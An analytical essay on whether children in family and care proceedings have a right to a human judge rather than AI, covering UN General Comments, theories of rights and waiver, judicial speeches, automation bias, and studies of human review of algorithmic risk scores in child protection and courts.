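The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child warned in General Comment No. 25 (2021), on the digital environment, that automated decisions can discriminate against children when the data behind them are biased or incomplete. It also asked states to make sure that nobody uses automated systems to limit children's opportunities or development, and that risk profiling doesn't unfairly target young suspects. General comments don't bind states, but courts often use them to help interpret the Convention on the Rights of the Child.

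The most relevant passage in General Comment No. 25 concerns digital court proceedings. The Committee thought that a lack of personal contact could harm the rehabilitation of young offenders, which often depends on building a relationship with them, and it asked states to provide in-person contact so that children can engage with the court. Supporters of human judges can cite this passage, but a youth worker could also provide the contact, and the General Comment does not require a human to decide a child's case.

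The Committee has also been drafting General Comment No. 27, on children's access to justice and to an effective remedy. It chose the subject at its 95th session, according to Child Rights Connect's *General Comments*, and invited responses to a draft in 2025. The University of Geneva's notes from a webinar with Committee members, *The Right of the Child to Access Justice and Effective Remedy* (2026), show that drafting was still under way in February 2026. The draft has no formal authority until the Committee adopts it, and its wording could change before then.

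The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's *Draft general comment No. 27* (2025) opens by noting that millions of children suffer violations of their rights without proper access to any remedy. In a later paragraph, quoted by Amnesty International (2025), the Committee identifies fear of reprisals and distrust of the system as obstacles, and says States should therefore offer "independent and impartial mechanisms that are trusted by the public, especially by children". "Mechanisms" could include software, and people can argue about whether software is independent and impartial, as they can about the similar words in Article 40 of the Convention. But because the mechanisms should also be trusted, whether AI would qualify depends partly on what children think. If teenagers came to trust AI with their cases more than they trust judges, this paragraph would favour AI.

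Children said in the Committee's consultations that they rarely seek justice because they worry about how adults will see their problem, according to a child-friendly guide to the draft from Child Rights Connect (2025), a network of children's rights organisations. The same fear would make a child less likely to insist on a human judge, so a right she has to claim for herself may not help her much.

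### Rights as choices and rights as protection

On the will theory of rights, the power to waive a right is central. Hart described the right-holder's control as having three parts: she can cancel the duty in advance, decide whether to enforce it after a breach, and give up any compensation she is due. On the interest theory, only some rights include the power to waive them.

In *Children's Rights: A Test-Case for Theories of Right* (1976), MacCormick tested the theories on a right that few people would deny, a child's right to care, food and, if possible, love. A baby can't release her parents from their duty to care for her, and nobody else may do it for her. A mother, for example, can't excuse the father from feeding their daughter. So nobody has the control that the will theory requires, yet the baby clearly has a right to care. In MacCormick's view, the law gives parents duties because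 the child already has a claim to be looked after.

Hart's account works better for rights such as the ownership of a house. If a child inherits a house, a representative manages it for her, but can only do what she could do herself if she were a competent adult. When she grows up, she takes over without anyone transferring the powers to her, so Hart regarded them as hers all along. If the right to a human judge worked the same way, a child's representative could accept an AI judge whenever a competent adult could. But if the law forbade everyone to waive a human judge, a strict will theorist would have to conclude that the state has a duty to provide one but that the child has no right to one. That is an odd result, because lawmakers often forbid waiver when they think an interest is especially important.

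The interest theory allows rights that nobody can waive, but whether this is one of them depends on what a human judge does for the child. If a human judge is valuable to B only because judges decide correctly, her guardian should accept software as soon as it is more accurate. If B's interest is in having somebody who understands what is at stake take responsibility for her future, an AI ruling would deprive her of that, and the guardian would need to show that she gained something more important, such as several months with a permanent family. In either case the benefit must go to B, so the guardian can't waive the right just because a quick ruling would suit her parents or save the court money.

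The theories differ less about teenagers. Under the will theory, a thirteen-year-old has part of the control because she can make some choices. The interest theory can lead to the same result because having a say in her own life is one of her interests. The Convention refers to children's "evolving capacities", their growing ability to exercise their rights themselves, and the International Commission of Jurists' *ICJ Submission on draft General Comment No. 27* calls for legal systems to recognise these capacities.

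Research on young suspects gives some idea of how fast these capacities develop. In 2003 Thomas Grisso and colleagues tested how well 927 Americans aged 11 to 17 and 466 young adults understood criminal proceedings. About a third of those aged 11 to 13, and a fifth of those aged 14 and 15, did as badly as seriously mentally ill adults whom a court would probably find unfit to stand trial. Those aged 16 and 17 did about as well as the young adults. Choosing between a human judge and software is simpler than defending a criminal charge, but a child who gives up a human judge should know how the software might go wrong and whether she could appeal. Many thirteen-year-olds would struggle to understand that, as would plenty of adults.

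### Sir Geoffrey Vos on acceptance and consent

Sir Geoffrey Vos (2023), in *Speech by the Master of the Rolls to the Law Society*, expected AI to take some very minor decisions at first, provided that people know which decisions a machine takes and can always appeal to a human judge. But he thought people were "unlikely ever to accept" machine decisions on intensely personal matters such as the welfare of children.

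Vos (2024), in *Are rights sufficiently human in the age of the machine?*, placed decisions on a spectrum from the mechanical, such as calculating a pension, to the "peculiarly human". His first example of a peculiarly human decision was whether to remove a child from her parents. He thought most people would find it inconceivable for a machine to make that decision, or perhaps even to help with it, because it depends on empathy.

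Six months later, in *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls*, Vos (2025) called his earlier prediction "perhaps too unequivocal". Others had persuaded him that some parents might prefer a machine to decide custody because it would take the emotion out of the decision. He remembered a school debate in which most people were sure the public would never put up with speed cameras.

These are predictions about what people will accept, which surveys or experience could disprove. A claim of right is about what courts owe people, and public opinion can't settle that. For example, a father who would never accept a ruling from a woman has no right to a male judge. Vos suggested in 2025 that in children's cases it may matter less whether the answer is right than whether society accepts it and empathises with it. The history of adoption is a strong reason to disagree. Much of society approved when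 around 185,000 babies of unmarried mothers in England and Wales went to adoptive families between 1949 and 1976, many of them after heavy pressure on the mothers.

In *Justice for all, justice for the accused*, Vos (2026) argued that people must have a fundamental right to have other humans decide the final outcome of their cases, unless they have accepted another method in advance. In April, he added in *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* (Vos, 2026) that people should give up this right only "with their eyes open", with fully informed consent and after careful debate and new legislation. In August, he repeated the consent requirement in *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary* (Vos, 2026) and described the right to a human decision, in family cases among others, as deeply entrenched in the constitution.

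He has become less definite about appeals. In 2023 he made an appeal to a human a condition of using machines, and in April 2026 he still expected human judges to make the final appeal decisions about people's basic rights. By August he was asking, without giving an answer, whether every case should keep a final appeal to a human judge.

Vos's main reason for treating courts differently from other public bodies is that they are the last resort. In *What a difference a year makes* (2025), he pointed out that if a judicial decision is still wrong after an appeal, usually nobody can do anything about it. For adults, this mostly supports having a human at the final stage. But if a child's parents don't appeal, the first hearing is her last resort, so the argument supports having a human judge there too.

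His reliance on consent is harder to defend. In 2024 he thought that requiring consent to automated decisions would serve no practical purpose, because people would give it as routinely as they accept cookies on a website. In April 2026 he made consent a condition of giving up a human judge, but predicted that in routine cases consent would "rapidly become automatic". Automatic consent is unlikely to be fully informed. It may not be free either, since a father who can't see his son until the court rules, and would wait several months for a judge, might agree to almost anything faster.

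Children don't fit the model well. In August, Vos saw no reason in principle why "competent commercial parties" should not agree to something like the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator, which drafts awards in small construction disputes for a human arbitrator to review. B is not a competent commercial party, and Vos leaves open who would consent for her. He said in February that AI would not solve every problem, particularly for vulnerable people in family and other courts.

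Vos's speeches aren't law, and the Master of the Rolls heads civil justice, not family justice. His successor may also take a different view. Legal Cheek's *Sir Colin Birss named next Master of the Rolls* (2026) reported in July that the King had approved the appointment of Birss, the judge who has led the judiciary's work on AI since 2023.

### A thirteen-year-old who objects

Suppose Ella, who is 13, and her brother Sam, who is four, have separated parents who each want the children to live with them. A judge could decide in eight months, while an approved AI system could rule next week. Both parents choose the AI, but Ella objects. She wants to speak to the person who decides, because her father's new partner frightens her and she hasn't told either parent. The table shows who would decide her case and Sam's under four possible rules.

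| Who can give up the human judge? | Ella's case | B's case |
|---|---|---|
| Both parents together | Software | Software, if B's parents agree |
| The child's guardian | Software, if the guardian agrees | Software, if the guardian agrees |
| Both parents, unless the child objects | A judge | Software, if B's parents agree, because she is too young to object |
| Nobody | A judge | A judge |

The best argument for letting the parents decide is that they don't need a court if they agree. They could settle where the children live by tossing a coin, and usually nobody would stop them. Some legal systems also let parents choose a private decision-maker. Since 2016, separated parents in England and Wales have been able to take many disputes about children to an arbitrator, although the courts can still intervene. In *Fawzy v. Fawzy* (2009), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that parents' freedom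 to raise their children includes the freedom to send a custody dispute to arbitration. A court would review the result if there was evidence that it threatened to harm the child. However, the arbitrators in these schemes are people, and they can talk to the child or arrange for someone else to do so.

Ella's parents also haven't agreed on where she should live, only on how to decide it, probably because each expects to win. Parents who settle a dispute themselves can change the arrangement if their daughter is miserable, but after a court order the parent who won can insist on it. More importantly, each parent can give up their own right to a judge, but not Ella's, which belongs to her. American courts treat child support similarly, and generally refuse to let a mother bargain away the father's payments, because the money is for the child. Neither of Ella's parents knows why she wants a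 judge, so their consent can't have taken her reason into account.

A guardian could talk to Ella alone, find out about the new partner and refuse the quick ruling. This is also the only one of the four rules under which somebody would ask whether a week or eight months is better for Sam. In its *Submission to the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child* (2025), Norway's national human rights institution (NIM) urges the Committee to clarify when states must appoint a guardian for a child whose parents fail to act in her best interests. But finding a guardian and letting her get to know the children would take up some of the time the software saves. Care proceedings also create a conflict of interest, because English guardians work for or through Cafcass, and quick rulings would reduce its heavy caseload. One part of the state would then be consenting for the child in a case where another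 part wants to remove her.

A veto would give Ella her judge without making her choose between her parents. Children in Cashmore and Parkinson's Australian interviews wanted something similar, a say without responsibility for the result. It also seems reasonable to require less understanding from a child who refuses an AI ruling than from one who accepts it, because refusing only keeps the ordinary protection in place. English medical law has the opposite asymmetry. Since the *Gillick* case in 1985, a child under 16 who understands enough can consent to treatment, but in 1992 the Court of Appeal approved treatment for a sixteen-year-old with anorexia who had refused it. Adults saw treatment as the safer choice, so they made it easier to accept than to refuse. If software became clearly more accurate than judges, the same reasoning would make it harder for Ella to refuse the software.

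The veto has practical problems too. Someone has to ask Ella in private, because she may otherwise be afraid to object, and before the software decides the case, because afterward she may object only because she dislikes the result. Courts would have to speak to many more children than they do now. Sam's silence doesn't mean that he agrees, but Ella's objection would make him wait eight months for a judge he never asked for, unless the court decided their cases separately and risked sending them to different homes.

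Making the right impossible to waive would prevent anyone from pressuring a child into giving it up. California has had a similar rule for police questioning since 2021: suspects under 18 must consult a lawyer before police question them in custody, and they can't waive the consultation. But a ban on waivers would also bind children who would do better without it. A sixteen-year-old who understands the choice, and whose parents and guardian all support a quick ruling, would still have to wait for a judge. If the software was also more accurate, a rule meant to protect her would leave her with a slower and worse decision.

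A ban on waiver makes the most sense when the state wants to remove a child or lock her up, because the state would both ask for the order and save money by not using a human judge. Parents in such cases may also have their own reasons for choosing a decision-maker. B's parents, who denied injuring her, might have preferred whichever judge, human or machine, seemed more likely to believe them.

In disputes between parents, waiver is easier to accept if both parents agree and the child, asked in private, doesn't object. For a child as young as Sam, an independent adult should also confirm that the quick ruling is better for him. That adult would have to spend time with him first, so Sam probably wouldn't get his ruling next week.

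## What a human in the loop adds

Judges could keep the decision and still save time if software proposed an outcome and they accepted or rejected it. A judge would still decide Ella's case, Sam might not have to wait eight months, and nobody would have to waive anything. This puts a human in the loop, meaning a person who must review or approve an AI output before it takes effect. Many laws on automated decisions require something like it. How well it protects a child depends on how often the judge notices that the software is wrong, and how often she overrules it when it is right.

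### When review adds errors

Suppose the software proposes the wrong outcome in a share e of cases. The reviewer corrects a share c of those errors, but she also wrongly overrides a share w of the sound proposals. The errors left at the end are the ones she missed plus the ones she introduced:

joint error = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

For example, in 1,000 cases with e = 0.10, c = 0.30 and w = 0.05, the software gets 100 wrong. The reviewer corrects 30 of them, which leaves 70. She also overrides 45 of the 900 sound proposals, so 115 cases are decided wrongly. The joint error is 0.115, higher than the software's 0.10 on its own.

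Review lowers the error rate only if the reviewer corrects more errors than she introduces:

ec > (1 − e)w

In other words, c/w must be larger than (1 − e)/e. When the software is wrong 10% of the time, the reviewer has to be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong proposal as a sound one. In the example, she is only six times as likely. If the software improves and is wrong only 2% of the time, she has to be more than 49 times as likely.

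| Invented example | Software wrong (e) | Errors corrected (c) | Sound proposals overridden (w) | Joint error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 30% | 5% | 11.5% |
| Sharper reviewer | 10% | 60% | 5% | 8.5% |
| Better software | 2% | 30% | 5% | 6.3% |
| Better software, cautious reviewer | 2% | 30% | 0.5% | 1.9% |

In the third row, the reviewer triples the error rate. She is just as skilled as in the first row, but she has far fewer errors to correct and more sound proposals that she could wrongly change.

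The comparisons with software alone and with judges alone both matter. If judges alone would get 15% of cases wrong, a joint error of 11.5% is an improvement on the present courts. Like the formula for bias and noise, this formula ignores what kind of mistake the court makes, and it works only where there is a correct answer.

### Why reviewers miss mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of error it causes. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the system didn't flag it. For example, a judge might never ask about a grandmother because an AI summary left her out. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation even though other evidence contradicts it. For example, a judge might remove a child because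 a draft order mentions a relapse, even though a drug test elsewhere in the file rules one out.

People accept an AI system's mistakes partly because correcting them takes effort. A judge can accept a draft order by signing it, but if she disagrees she has to write a new one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work, or if they had a more favourable attitude to AI.

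A draft can also influence a judge who doesn't accept it, because of anchoring, which is the tendency to stay close to the first figure one sees. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which is about pathologists, tests for anchoring by checking whether their estimates move towards the AI's, and separately tests for automation bias by checking whether they make new errors once they have AI support. A judge who thinks a draft gives a father too little time may add one weekend a month, when without the draft she would have given him half the week.

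*Man and machine* (2026), a review of work on AI and judicial decisions, lists anchoring studies among its research on judges. In one such study, from 2006, Birte Englich and colleagues had German legal professionals roll loaded dice to determine the sentence that a prosecutor demanded for a shoplifter. Those who rolled a high number gave an average sentence of almost eight months, and those who rolled a low one gave just over five. They had rolled the dice themselves, so they knew the number meant nothing. An AI draft is much harder to dismiss because it usually contains information.

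Better software can make a reviewer less alert. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for tools, much as airport staff search X-rays of bags. When half the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%. If judges react to drafts in the same way, c will fall as e falls, and both changes will make the condition for useful review harder to meet.

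Heavy caseloads add to these problems. The Superior Court of Los Angeles handles up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases, where the alleged debtor usually hasn't responded. Court lawyers spend an average of four minutes on each request, checking more than a dozen legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects serious enough to have prevented it. They had sampled 92 of these cases from requests without looking at the outcome. The court had granted all 92, although six had such defects. People under pressure approve a creditor's paperwork too readily even when no AI is involved, as in these cases.

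### A report for the Children's Court in Victoria

In 2023 a child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria used ChatGPT to draft a report for the Children's Court. The main account is *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), by the state's privacy regulator, the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC). The case concerned a young child whose parents were charged with sexual offences, though not against the child. The court had already removed the child under interim orders and needed the report to decide what should happen in the longer term.

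One passage of the report recorded that the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes. A later passage cited the same doll as a sign of the parents' strengths, because they had provided "age-appropriate toys". The worker claimed to have checked and edited ChatGPT's text. A team manager then reviewed and approved the report, and the department submitted it to the court. About a week later, on the day of another hearing, one of the department's lawyers read it and noticed the strange language and the weak risk assessment. The department withdrew the report and submitted a new one. OVIC concluded that the faults had not changed any decision about the child.

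The worker and the manager had both reviewed the text before it reached the court, and neither removed a contradiction that reversed the meaning of a key fact. The worker had used ChatGPT partly to save time, and someone trying to save time is less likely to check the output carefully. The manager's review shows that a second reviewer adds little if they don't compare the text with the evidence.

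The department then went through 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled within a year. It found signs of possible ChatGPT use in 100 of them, although the risk assessment didn't seem as badly affected in any of these. The reviewers often couldn't tell whether a poor passage came from ChatGPT or from a poor social worker, and they sometimes disagreed. Nearly 900 of the department's roughly 7,000 employees had visited the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023. The department emailed them to ask what they had used it for, and ten replied.

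OVIC found that the department had seriously breached two privacy principles, on the accuracy and security of personal information, because it had no controls aimed at generative AI. It also found that the worker had more likely than not entered names and other personal details into ChatGPT, which the worker denied. OVIC ordered the department to forbid child protection staff to use such tools, and to block ChatGPT, Copilot and similar services from November 2024 until 5 November 2026. It did not rely on telling staff to check more carefully, because it judged the risks in child protection too great to manage with policy and guidance alone. The department accepted that it had breached the principles and agreed to comply.

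### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Reviewers have done much better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports possible child neglect, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016 the worker has also seen a score from 1 to 20 from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that uses county records to predict, among other things, whether the child will later be removed from home. If the predicted risk of removal is very high, the screen displays a recommendation to investigate, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to dismiss the report.

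A technical fault let De-Arteaga and colleagues study how workers responded to incorrect scores, which it would have been unethical to show them deliberately. For some time the system calculated certain inputs incorrectly, often as zero, so workers saw scores that were too low or too high, though most were only slightly wrong. The researchers later calculated the correct scores and compared them with how workers had handled 11,802 reports from before and after the tool was introduced.

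Workers used the tool but didn't follow it blindly. Among families whose correct score called for the high-risk warning, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the tool to 71% afterwards. But when the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of families whose correct score was higher than the one shown, and about 30% of the rest. These extra investigations seem to have been justified, because more than half of them led the county to offer services to the family, compared with 15% of the other investigations in that range.

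Workers were less good at resisting false alarms. They investigated 66% of all families with a high-risk warning, and 57% of those whose warning was a mistake. Some of those 57% may have been the right decision, since a family with a modest score can still need a visit because of what the caller said. Still, people seem to find it easier to add concern to a low score than to dismiss a high one.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest some reasons why the workers caught so much. They could still hear the caller's account and look up the county's records themselves, where the correct information remained. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child abuse hotline workers, found that less experienced workers' decisions followed the scores more closely than those of senior colleagues who had made such decisions before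 the tool arrived. A court that starts using AI drafts today has judges who know how to decide without them, but it may not have such judges in twenty years.

### Race and the Allegheny tool

One of the county's main reasons for introducing the tool was to reduce racial bias, according to GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a research group's summary of its own paper. In the paper, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the county had just followed the scores. The county then sent them corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022). For cases where workers had a choice, the table gives the share of children whose reports led, or would have led, to an investigation.

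| | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

Workers thus removed most of the extra disparity the tool would have produced alone. But the simulated rule would have investigated 58% of all children, far more than the workers did, which may explain part of its larger disparity. A fairer comparison would have both investigate the same number of families.

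The first analysis had also found the tool alone more accurate than workers who used it, at 51.0% compared with 46.5%. With the corrected data, the tool scored 48.4% and the workers 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues now think the data can't show which is more accurate. Accuracy was measured by agreement with later removals from home, which depend partly on the workers' own choices. They compare judging workers by this measure to judging players "at a game they are not actually playing", because workers are trying to decide whether a family needs a visit now, which isn't what the tool predicts.

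Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, object that a county without human screeners is purely theoretical, since nobody designed the tool to work that way. Using records from 2010 to 2020, they compared workers who had the tool with workers in earlier years who didn't. Before the tool, reports involving Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation. The tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points. It also reduced the gap in removals within three months by about 1.7 points, roughly half. Most of the change came from the highest-risk reports, where an investigation was the default.

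Cheng's team compares workers using the tool with the tool alone, and credits the workers with restraining it. Rittenhouse and colleagues compare workers with and without the tool, and conclude that it restrained them. Both can be right because the comparisons differ. How much the tool helped is less certain. De-Arteaga and colleagues saw no significant change in disparities, and Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023) reports that an earlier evaluation found no large or consistent racial differences in the tool's effects. Rittenhouse's coauthors, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, helped develop the tool, so it would be useful for researchers without that connection to repeat the study.

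### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together?*, by the economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, provides the best evidence that a human and an algorithm together can outperform a human alone. In a large Colorado county, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which new reports to investigate. For 17 months from November 2020, a computer randomly determined whether a team could see a family's risk score, again from 1 to 20. The trial covered 4,681 children. The teams did not have to use the score, but they recorded it in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

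The researchers then looked at hospital records, which neither the social workers nor the tool's designers controlled. Children whose families the teams had assessed with the score had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries. They also did better on a broader index of harm, but the average difference was small (0.05 standard deviations) and barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). The benefit seems to have been greatest for the children in most danger. The teams chose different families to investigate when they had the score, but did not investigate more families overall.

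The teams that had the score also did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. The score summarised a family's past contact with child protection and did not include the new allegation, so a child with no history could have a low score and an urgent report of abuse. Meeting notes suggest that teams talked more about what had changed in the family once they had its history in a single number. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone. They had to calculate this because the law did not allow them to test letting the algorithm decide by itself.

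Elsewhere in Colorado, a similar tool seems to have changed very little. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, where teams discussed 207 reports, some of which had a score. They found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. Workers ignored middling scores and explained away scores that contradicted their own view, often by saying that the tool relied too heavily on old records. That complaint was fair, but workers who always find a reason to dismiss a score they disagree with won't learn anything from it.

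All of these studies concern social workers deciding, usually within minutes, whether to visit a family. A mistaken visit is intrusive, and a missed one can be disastrous, but neither settles where a child will live. A judge in a care case hears evidence and argument from both sides, decides once, and may make an order that no court will undo. We therefore can't infer from the percentages how well judges would review AI drafts. The teams succeeded because they knew something important that the algorithm didn't, and this plausibly applies to judges too. Judges would have that kind of advantage over software given only the file if they had questioned the parents, but not if they had merely skimmed the same file.

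### Judges with risk scores

Judges in American criminal courts have used risk scores for years, with mostly disappointing results. Megan Stevenson found in 2018 that when Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score before deciding on bail, they released only slightly more defendants, and the effect faded as the judges returned to their old habits. In Virginia, she and Jennifer Doleac found no detectable gain in public safety.

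Judges also differ in which recommendations they reject. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe Alex Albright's study of Kentucky, where the racial gap in detention grew after the scores were introduced. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. In the formula, w was higher for one group than for the other, which a court would miss if it measured only the average.

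Maryland officials sometimes miscalculated the sentence that the state's guidelines recommended, which allowed a test, similar to the one in Allegheny, of how people respond to wrong recommendations. In violent cases, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly too low but discount those that were mistakenly too high. A reviewer may therefore reliably catch errors in one direction but almost none in the other.

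The only randomised trial in this group took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge saw a risk assessment in some bail cases and not in others. Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the assessment did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Decisions based on the assessments alone would generally have been worse than the judge's, so the human in the loop was worth having. These were simple scoring tools that gave judges a number to consider, whereas a modern language model can produce a finished order with reasons.

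### Lawyers with AI recommendations

Experiments with language models have so far mostly used law students. In one by Jonathan Choi and colleagues, 59 students wrote legal documents much faster with GPT-4, while the quality changed little. In another, 206 students read legal complaints. Those who had AI highlighting in the original text finished 30% sooner with no measurable loss of quality, but AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality. This is a reason for caution in family courts, where summaries are among the most popular uses of AI.

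Worledge and colleagues tested something closer to judicial review. They built an assistant that checks a debt case against seven legal requirements, recommends an answer on each, and links to the quotation or table that supports it. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students reviewed 12 real cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. In half of the reviews, the student could see the assistant's recommendations. With the assistant, accuracy on the average requirement was 5.3 percentage points higher, and the students needed 26% less time.

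The results also show when review improved on the AI alone.

| Requirement | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Amounts match the original claim | 90% | 93% | 91% |

In the first three rows the students corrected more errors than they introduced, and in the last they did the opposite. The differences between the AI alone and the students with AI are small and could be due to chance. Overall, the students caught most of the AI's mistakes but accepted some that students working without it had avoided.

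A court could probably use such a tool to check whether a care application contains all the required documents. Most of a children's case can't be checked so easily. The student could click on a payment date to confirm it in seconds, but a judge can't confirm from a line in the file that a girl would be happier with her father. Links also help reviewers catch errors of commission more than errors of omission, because a reviewer can't click on a page the software failed to cite. Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which family judges decided realistic cases with and without an AI draft.

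### Green's critique of oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that rely on people to supervise algorithms. He argued that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies create a false sense of security. A government can adopt a doubtful system and defend it by pointing to the human supervisor. If something goes wrong, the supervisor is blamed rather than the officials who bought the system. Madeleine Clare Elish has called someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

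Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision at all and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then be able to examine and approve the agency's justification.

The Allegheny and Colorado studies show people correcting an algorithm in real child protection cases. This is the kind of evidence Green asks for, but it only partly answers him, because it supports oversight only in the places where it was tested. A broader 2024 review by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues favours Green. It pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, but adding people tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. If that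 pattern holds in court, a judge's review will help most while the software is still worse than the judge.

Another reply is that correcting errors isn't the only reason to involve a person. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argued in 2023 that humans in the loop can have several roles, such as protecting dignity, taking responsibility, or slowing a process down, and that laws should specify which role the person is meant to fill. A judge might be worth having in B's case because she takes responsibility for B's future, even if she never improves on the software's accuracy. However, she can take responsibility only if she could realistically have decided otherwise. Green's complaint therefore also applies to a judge with four minutes and a well-written draft, who is formally answerable for a choice she hardly made.

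### Time, evidence and a first opinion

A judge needs enough time to disagree with a draft. Reading B's 2,600-page file once, at two minutes a page, would take about 87 hours. She has to spend at least some of the hours a draft saves on checking it, or c will fall. Courts may be tempted to give her more cases instead, because she now has AI.

The judge also needs evidence that the software didn't select for her. The workers in Allegheny could detect wrong scores because they could hear the allegation and open the records. A judge similarly needs the original documents, the chance to question the parents and social workers, and someone who can tell her what the child wants. It would also help if she regularly read a sample of the pages that the draft never mentions.

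It probably helps if the judge forms a view before she sees the AI's draft. She could note her provisional decision and main reasons, then read the draft and explain any change of mind. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that designs which made users think first, for example by asking for their own answer before showing the AI's, reduced overreliance more than explanations alone did. Users liked the most effective designs least. Forming an opinion first doesn't fully prevent overreliance, though. In 2024 Emely Rosbach and colleagues reported on 28 pathology experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI. Wrong advice led them to abandon correct first estimates at a rate of 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors worse.

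Courts should also make it equally easy to agree and disagree with the draft. If a judge has to justify only her departures from it, disagreeing takes more work than agreeing. Courts can measure c and w by giving judges invented or closed cases in which some of the drafts contain deliberate mistakes. Airport security uses the same method when it projects images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real bags.

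Together these safeguards use up much of the time the draft was supposed to save. By the end of her five-day hearing, Judge Hesford had questioned witnesses and could have written down her own view of how B was hurt. An AI draft at that point might have helped her find a page she had overlooked and spared her some writing, but B would have waited almost as long.

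## Forms the right can take in law

Most rules on AI in court let judges use an AI draft and specify only which part of the work a person must do. They take five main forms. The strongest would make having a human judge part of the right to a fair trial. The others require a human to make the final decision, let people refuse a fully automated decision, guarantee an appeal to a human against a machine's decision, or allow a machine to decide with the parties' consent.

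### A right implied in fair-trial treaties

Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, entitles everyone to a fair and public hearing by a "competent, independent and impartial tribunal established by law", both for criminal charges and for civil disputes about their rights. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights uses nearly the same words. Neither article says the tribunal must be human. Farooqui thinks both imply it, but accepts that Article 6 doesn't state it. Governments drafted the Convention in 1950, when no machine could have acted as a judge.

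Satterthwaite, the UN's independent expert on judges and lawyers, believes that the right to an independent and impartial tribunal "requires access to a human ...". The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, has called this right absolute. If the right includes a human judge, a backlog of cases could not justify doing without one.

Her reading has limited legal weight. UN experts can't bind states, and she gives her conclusion in one sentence without citing a court or treaty body that had reached it before. It is also unclear whether "access" means a human judge at the first hearing or only a way to reach one eventually. She lists automated decisions on air passengers' complaints, supervised by a judge, among the promising ways to reduce delay. She also thinks people with small claims should not be required to give up human adjudication,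 which leaves open whether they may choose to.

A 2020 ruling by the European Court of Human Rights gives the implied right better support. The case concerned an Icelandic appeal judge whom the justice minister had appointed in breach of national rules. The Court held that a tribunal must consist of judges chosen on merit, with technical competence and moral integrity. Software might be competent, but it is odd to ask whether it has moral integrity. However, the Court was protecting people from political appointments and had no reason to consider machines. It also interprets the Convention in the light of present-day conditions, so it could eventually accept a tribunal the drafters never imagined.

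Farooqui also reports Marcin Górski's argument that software can never be independent because the people who design and train it control it. A state could respond by giving judges control of the software, but the software would then depend on those judges.

Supporters of the implied right disagree about what it forbids. According to Farooqui, the Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe, which represents European lawyers, argued in 2021 for a right to a human judge at every stage and said judges should not delegate even part of a decision to AI. A judge might breach that right by adopting an AI's proposal for dividing a child's time between her parents. Farooqui's own version requires only that judges make or "superintend" the final decision, which might allow a judge to supervise a thousand automated rulings and read few of them.

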